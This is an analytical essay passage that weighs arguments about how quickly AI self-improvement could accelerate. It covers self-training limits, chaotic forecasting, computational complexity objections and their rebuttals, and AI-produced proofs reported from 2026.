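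Without an outside checker, a model's gains from training on its own output can run out quickly. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 15 rounds on questions it had generated, counting its most common answer as correct. Its accuracy on separate test problems peaked in round 4 and later declined. To see why, they fitted a small language model to each round's text and measured how much harder the next round's text was to predict. By round 3 the difference was zero, so the model was mostly training on what it could already write. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same danger more generally: models that train repeatedly on their own output tend to lose diversity and may forget earlier skills.

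The decline fits Benthall's view that a mind can't learn much by consulting only itself. The successes fit it less well, because a perfect Bayesian agent would have learned nothing from them. It would already know what every program outputs and which theorems follow from which axioms, since both are matters of calculation. Real models gain from checking their own work only because they calculate imperfectly. On Benthall's list, these gains belong under accuracy and speed, where he expected self-improvement to be "particularly limited".

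Nobody knows how far this can go. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) prove that a system of this type can expand its stock of proved theorems exponentially, given certain assumptions about how well training works and provided that theorems form a well-connected network in which each leads easily to others. Even then, proving more theorems would not necessarily make the system more intelligent. Such systems tend to produce needlessly complicated theorems of no fundamental interest, a tendency Chen and Li try to correct.

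### Data from the outside world

An agent can't learn from self-play whether a drug works or how a government will react to a crisis. Questions like these require observations, which some domains supply much faster than others. Sotala draws on a 1992 comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters become good at their work, while parole officers, stock brokers and intelligence analysts often don't. A weather forecaster faces the same task every day and soon finds out whether the forecast was right, whereas an intelligence analyst gets a different problem each time and may never learn the answer. A machine doing the analyst's job would have the same trouble, however fast it could think.

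Bostrom would reply that a new machine needn't start by running its own experiments, because the results of many earlier ones are already on the Internet. Benthall excludes this by requiring that improvement be autonomous, since a machine that reads the Internet takes in outside data. But Bostrom never imposed that condition, and his example of a machine that reads a library doesn't meet it. Benthall's argument is therefore about a machine cut off from new data and hardware, unlike the one Bostrom describes. Several of the paper's early readers said they had always assumed that a dangerous system would have to reach beyond its own code.

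The Internet won't help much with questions that nobody has investigated. A machine's progress on those questions depends on how fast experiments can be run. A more intelligent machine may choose better experiments and learn more from each, but it can't learn a treatment's five-year effects in a week unless it finds an earlier sign that reliably predicts them.

### Chaos and forecasting horizons

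The strongest argument for steeply rising recalcitrance comes from chaotic systems, in which tiny errors grow exponentially. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains why an agent can never eliminate those errors. Every instrument has finite precision, every theory is reliable only where someone has tested it, and every calculation involves some rounding.

Suppose, for illustration, that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Data that are k times more precise then extend the forecast by 2 × log₂(k) days. Tenfold precision adds about a week, a thousandfold 20 days and a millionfold 40. If the effort of collecting data rises in proportion to their precision, each additional 20 days takes a thousand times as much effort as the last. Measured in days of forecast, recalcitrance then rises exponentially, faster than Benthall's straight line or any power of intelligence.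 It probably rises even faster for the real atmosphere, because small disturbances tend to grow faster than large ones.

Heninger (2023) uses pinball as an example. Each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table, uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. An error the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk after 12 bounces. A player who could measure the ball's starting position a thousand times more precisely could predict only about four more bounces.

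Sotala accepts that such limits exist but denies that people are close to them. He wrote his first draft in 2016, before Benthall posted his paper, to answer others who had argued that the world is too unpredictable for intelligence to keep being useful. In his revised manuscript, he treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from small amounts of data, which actions will best serve one's goals. This is close to Benthall's focus on prediction, yet Sotala concludes that a machine could do substantially better than people.

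His best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament on world events run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The project scored forecasts on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.5. At the end of the first year, the best participants, called superforecasters, scored 0.25, and the others scored 0.37. The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead, and they beat professional analysts who had access to classified data. Most had no special expertise in the subjects. This small group could hardly have predicted three times as far ahead with no better data if chaos had been the main obstacle for ordinary forecasters.

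Sotala thinks machines could predict better than people, who can mentally simulate only about three causal factors at a time. He cautions that adding computer memory wouldn't by itself give a mind more working memory, which may depend on how well it separates relevant information from the rest. There is also less room for improvement in longer-term forecasts. In an earlier study by Tetlock, highly educated experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that such forecasting was impossible. Such conclusions can change, since weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. But even if machines can surpass human forecasters, it is unclear how quickly they would do so. Sotala called a rise to dominance within days or weeks plausible in his first abstract, but omitted that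 claim from the revised one.

Another reply is that an agent can often control what it can't predict. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, which swings chaotically. Vibrating it fast enough keeps it upright and makes its position easy to predict. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* adds that the more control an agent has over outcomes, the less it needs long-range forecasts. A good pinball player watches the ball and uses the flippers when it comes within reach, rather than planning twelve bounces ahead. This works only where the agent can observe often and act with enough force. Nobody has found a comparable way to control the atmosphere, and a machine would need equipment and energy from outside to do so, which is where Benthall expects the difficulty to lie.

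Chaos is also less of an obstacle to self-improvement than to controlling world events. A machine that redesigns its own software has to predict how the new version will perform, but it doesn't have to predict chaotic systems such as the weather. It can check its prediction by running the new version, though a large model may need months of training first.

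## Objections from computational complexity, and the replies

A machine must design a new version of itself before it can test it. Several critics of the intelligence explosion argue that design is a hard problem in the technical sense, so even a more intelligent machine would soon get stuck. This approach is attractive for the same reason that prediction attracted Benthall. Adams (2026) argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that intelligence has no technical definition, whereas hardness has one in complexity theory.

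### What complexity theory measures

Complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, n. Sorting n items by comparing them takes about n × log n steps. Checking every pair of items takes about n² steps, so a list twice as long takes four times the work. Checking every subset takes 2^n steps, so one extra item doubles the work. A computer that performs a billion steps a second needs about a second for 2^30 steps, 37 years for 2^60 and 39 billion years for 2^90. Theorists call a problem intractable if, for every method of solving it, the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of n.

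Such results usually describe the worst case, which may be rare. They also ignore constant factors, so two programs count as equally good if their running times grow at the same rate, even if one is a thousand times faster. And they describe what happens as the input size grows without limit, while every real mind and computer is finite, an objection that *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) calls immediate.

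### Naam's model of machine design

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, quantified the argument in his blog post *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*. He began with computational chemistry, where simulating molecules is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s. Even the fastest and crudest methods take time proportional to n². By analogy, he supposed that designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of effort. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could supply 2 units of effort. Its successor would therefore have an intelligence of √2, or about 1.41, which is only 70 percent of the AI's own.

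In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen quotes Naam at length and points out that this can't be literally right, because the AI could copy itself with almost no effort and get a successor 100 percent as intelligent.

The figure of 70 percent also conflicts with Naam's own example. It is right only if a designer of intelligence 1 can build no more than a mind of intelligence 1 in the time available, but the team in the example has intelligence 1 and has just built a 2. In a follow-up post, Naam used a reader's spreadsheet in which an intelligence of 1 can create a 2, as in the example. If the cost is N², the team spent 4 units of effort. Its AI can spend 8 in the same time, which is enough to build a successor of 2.83. The next designs reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the series levels off at 4. Naam concluded that almost any nonlinear difficulty prevents a runaway.

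The ceiling depends on giving every designer the same amount of time and making each one start from scratch. With twice as long per design, the series levels off at 8 instead of 4. If designers keep what their predecessors achieved, there is no ceiling at all. Suppose that reaching intelligence I takes a total effort of I², and that the machine supplies effort at a rate equal to its intelligence:

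d(I²)/dt = I, so dI/dt = 1/2

Growth is then linear. One more unit of intelligence takes about 2I units of work, so Naam's quadratic complexity is the same as Benthall's linear recalcitrance. The table compares the two versions for several levels of complexity.

| Total cost of intelligence N | Ceiling with fixed time and a fresh start | Growth if effort accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| N^1.5 | 8 | Accelerating, but slower than exponential |
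| N² | 4 | Linear |
| N³ | 2.8 | Decelerating, without a limit |
| e^N | 3.1 | Roughly the logarithm of time |

Naam's conclusion holds only if the computation needed to design a mind grows steeply enough with its intelligence. Exponential growth would nearly halt progress, and Naam thought it quite possible because many real problems grow exponentially harder with size. His examples were the traveling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), the simulation of quantum systems, and some cases of protein folding. But size in those problems means the number of cities or particles, and Naam gave no reason why a mind's intelligence should play the same role. Protein folding has also turned out to be a poor example. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments, by learning from known structures instead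 of simulating the physics.

### Searching the library of programs

Thore Husfeldt, a computer scientist who works on algorithms, asks how anyone would find a superintelligent program. Husfeldt (2015), in *Monstret i Turings bibliotek* ("The Monster in the Library of Turing"), imagines a library that holds every possible computer program. He accepts that one of the volumes describes a mind far better than any human brain. But most of the volumes are gibberish, and checking them one by one is hopeless. With an alphabet of 128 characters, a computer that had examined a billion programs a second since the Big Bang would still not have checked every 13-character program, and a program that prints "Hello, world!" takes 23 characters.

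Programmers write that program in a few seconds because they don't search blindly. Husfeldt grants this, and also that evolution found the human brain by a long series of small improvements. But he claims that nobody knows how to recognize such a path or follow it efficiently. He thought the field's turn from symbolic reasoning to machine learning was unlikely to lead there.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing* (2015) that the library must have a great deal of structure, or nobody could write useful software. He compared Husfeldt's argument with William Dembski's attempt to show that Darwinian evolution is impossible, which relied on a hidden assumption that the space of organisms has no structure. Häggström stressed that Husfeldt, unlike Dembski, did not hide his assumptions. Häggström and Husfeldt had different intuitions about how easy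 the library is to navigate. Häggström thought that people could imitate evolution and also use their own intelligence to make larger jumps.

Later developments in machine learning strongly support Häggström's side of this exchange. A language model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2^112,000,000,000 possible settings, vastly more than the number of Husfeldt's 13-character programs. Training finds a good setting in weeks or months by repeatedly adjusting the parameters in whatever direction reduces the model's errors.

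Husfeldt and Häggström also disagreed about simulating a brain. Bostrom had written that once researchers can emulate small pieces of brain tissue automatically, only scaling remains. Husfeldt answered that scaling is the whole problem. Häggström saw no reason for the required computation to grow exponentially. In the comments under Häggström's post, Husfeldt said he had never claimed that it did, and that quadratic growth would be bad enough. Another commenter noted that each neuron has only about a thousand connections. With 10^11 neurons, a program that handles every pair must compute 10^22 interactions, while one that follows only the actual connections must compute 10^14.

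Husfeldt's argument is mainly about reaching human level, but recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense matters most after that. Once a human-level machine exists, somebody has already found a way through the library to that point. The search might become much harder just beyond it, but the size of the library gives no reason to expect that. Husfeldt admitted that he was betting civilization on the hardness of a problem he couldn't define, and he concluded that it might be wise to take Bostrom's worry seriously anyway.

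### Hard problems and good-enough answers

An earlier argument relied on P versus NP, the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that an intelligence explosion would follow if people built AI by an "extendible method", one that they or the AI could easily improve. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2012), in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*, replied that no such method exists if P and NP differ, which most theorists believe they do.

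McDermott's definition of an extendible method required each improved program to solve, in polynomial time, every problem up to a certain size in one of the hardest classes in NP, and that size had to increase with each step. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied that an intelligence explosion needs only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms people. Muehlhauser later reported that he had sent McDermott this reply and that McDermott agreed.

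Branwen reconstructs the general form of the argument to see where it fails. The argument is that most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent are NP-hard or worse, so even the best agent can solve only small cases of them. A better agent therefore solves slightly larger cases than its rivals, earns slightly greater rewards and has little more effect on the world in the long run. The same holds for every AI, so all of them together change little. Branwen thinks the reasoning is valid but that nearly every premise is doubtful or false.

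His most persuasive evidence comes from the traveling salesman problem, which is NP-hard. The number of possible routes through 85,900 cities has more than 386,000 digits, far too many to search exhaustively. Researchers have still found the shortest route for a case of that size and proved that it is the shortest, so a large case need not be a worst case. By 2007 they had also found a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible, which shows how little a user may lose by accepting an approximation. Training a neural network to the best possible fit is also NP-hard in general, but companies get useful networks without reaching that fit.

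Branwen also argues that complexity theory ignores differences in speed and resources. Better code and specialized chips can make a program run many times faster, and an AI could acquire more computers. These gains help a lot when running time grows polynomially with problem size. A machine a million times faster can handle a problem a thousand times larger if running time grows as n², but only about 20 items larger if it grows as 2^n. Speed therefore helps little with problems that require exponential time, where Branwen's argument depends on approximation and on typical cases being easier than the worst.

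He next argues that small advantages can have large effects. In 2016 the best chess program, Komodo, was rated 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, peaked at 2882. These ratings imply that Komodo would score about 94 percent against him. If every game ended in a win or a loss, Komodo would win 99.8 percent of five-game matches. Similarly, a stock-market edge of one percent a year can grow into a fortune. But the chess example can't establish whether gains in AI research compound in this way, which is what the returns parameter r measures.

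Branwen's comparison with animals has a similar limit. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's, and he supposes that each added neuron brought less benefit than the one before. Humans still transformed the planet, which is good evidence that enormous consequences are possible despite diminishing returns. But evolution took millions of years to add those neurons, so the example provides little evidence about whether a takeoff would be fast.

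A Reddit user called lazygraduatestudent, who studies complexity theory, partly disagreed with the essay. The user accepted its points about constant factors and typical cases but added that many problems are hard in practice as well as in theory. Computing who would win with perfect play from a random position in the board game Go might be impossible even for a computer the size of a galaxy. But an AI doesn't need to do this to beat every human player, since people can't do it either.

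The same user argued that a superintelligence probably couldn't break well-made encryption. Branwen answered that it would bypass the encryption by attacking the devices at either end, as intelligence agencies do. The user thought this still meant that the machine was not omnipotent and that people would know what they had to defend. Such problems, like chaos, may limit a machine's power over the world more than they limit its ability to improve itself.

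The user also argues that recalcitrance could be high. If designing intelligent systems is hard enough, a machine that took people 50 years to build might need another 100 to improve its own design by a factor of two, even with far more computing power. This is possible, but the numbers are hypothetical, and no theorem in complexity theory makes them more likely than others.

### Attempts at a proof

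In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) write that they prove building human-like AI is intractable, and that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys". If they are right, recalcitrance becomes prohibitive before a machine reaches human level.

They imagine an engineer with unlimited access to examples of human behavior, each pairing a situation with what a person did in it. The engineer needs a program of limited length that picks a human-like response slightly more often than chance. If 10 of 1,000 possible responses would be human-like, a random choice succeeds 1 percent of the time, so the program has to succeed slightly more than 1 percent of the time. They argue that even this task is intractable.

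The proof links the engineer's task to a problem that theorists already considered hard. In that problem, someone receives samples of inputs and outputs and must determine whether a short program predicts the outputs perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the engineer had an efficient learning method, anyone could run it on the samples and see whether it found a program that beats chance. This would solve the hard problem quickly, so they conclude that no such method can exist.

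Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this step. The samples in the hard problem can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, while the engineer's examples come from people. Human behavior is highly structured. A record of chess moves, for instance, follows the rules of chess. A method that learns from human examples may therefore fail on arbitrary ones, in which case it doesn't solve the hard problem. The appendix to the original paper requires a method that learns "regardless of the distribution", a much stronger demand than learning to imitate people.

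To show that something must be wrong with the argument, Guerzhoy replaces human behavior with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, yet neural networks did so successfully in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. On Guerzhoy's reading, van Rooij and colleagues proved that some tasks that look learnable are not, which theorists had known for decades.

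The objection looks decisive against the proof, though Guerzhoy acknowledges that it doesn't establish the opposite conclusion. He also considers repairing the argument by finding a part of human behavior that is unlearnable, such as the messages a person encrypts with a secret random key. Neither a machine nor another person could learn to predict those messages, so the machine's failure would reveal nothing interesting about AI. A better repair would have to describe human behavior mathematically and show that no learning method has built-in assumptions that suit it.

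Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original paper. Guerzhoy (2026) added an argument from evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. If producing creatures with human-level language is intractable for any physical process, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. He finds it easier to believe that P equals NP, though most theorists reject that. The simpler response is to deny that the task is intractable. Van Rooij and Guest still include the claim that AI systems "cannot scale" in their guidance for psychologists on mistakes to avoid with AI.

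In 2019 the mathematician Samuel Alexander made an argument about design instead of learning. He measured the intelligence of an idealized machine by the ordinals it can describe and knows to be ordinals. Ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity, so after 0, 1, 2 and all the rest comes a first infinite ordinal, then the next, and so on. If a machine builds a successor alone, knows the successor's complete program and knows that everything the successor believes is true, then the designer can describe an ordinal larger than every one the successor can describe. The designer therefore ranks higher than its successor. Since any descending series of ordinals must end, any line of such designs must end too.

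The theorem has a large loophole for designers who collaborate. If two machines each write half of a program and neither knows the whole, the program may rank above both. The theorem also doesn't apply to developers of language models, since they don't know that everything their models assert is true. Alexander's measure doesn't include speed, so a successor that is a thousand times faster doesn't rank any higher for it.

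### Two results from autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, AI systems produced proofs about computational hardness that make it possible to test some of these claims. The first concerned two problems that theorists had long used as standards of difficulty. In 3SUM, a program must determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the all-pairs shortest paths problem, it must find the shortest route between every two points in a network. Theorists had conjectured that no method could lower the exponents in their running times, n² and n³, by any fixed amount.

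Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both conjectures in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026). An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which they simplified and strengthened. Branwen had warned that limits of this kind may rest on conjectures that turn out to be false.

The practical gain is tiny, because the exponents fell only from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the new method for 3SUM saves about 1 percent of the steps, ignoring constant factors, which could easily cancel the saving. The method would halve the work only for lists of about 10^376 numbers or more, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Later work may lower the exponents further, but for now the result shows that a machine can make a major discovery about algorithms and gain almost no speed from it, the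 kind of diminishing return Naam had in mind. It doesn't show that machines have run out of faster methods in general, because most software progress in AI doesn't come from solving these two problems exactly.

In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P and NP differ. Scott Aaronson explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that the question had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square table whose formulas differ only in their plus and minus signs. A computer can find the determinant of a 30-by-30 table with about 10,000 multiplications, while the best general method known for the permanent takes more than 10 billion steps. The new proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications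 can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the table.

This barrier applies to every machine that computes in that way, however intelligent, but only to exact answers for all tables. In 2001 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a random-sampling method that approximates the permanent in polynomial time whenever the table has no negative entries. The barrier therefore doesn't rule out approximation, the same workaround Branwen described for the traveling salesman problem.

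The proof's discovery is also evidence against the idea that hard problems keep machines close to human performance. Deciding whether a statement has a formal proof below a given length is NP-hard in general, so mathematicians and machines face the same worst case. AI systems still found a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for more than four decades.
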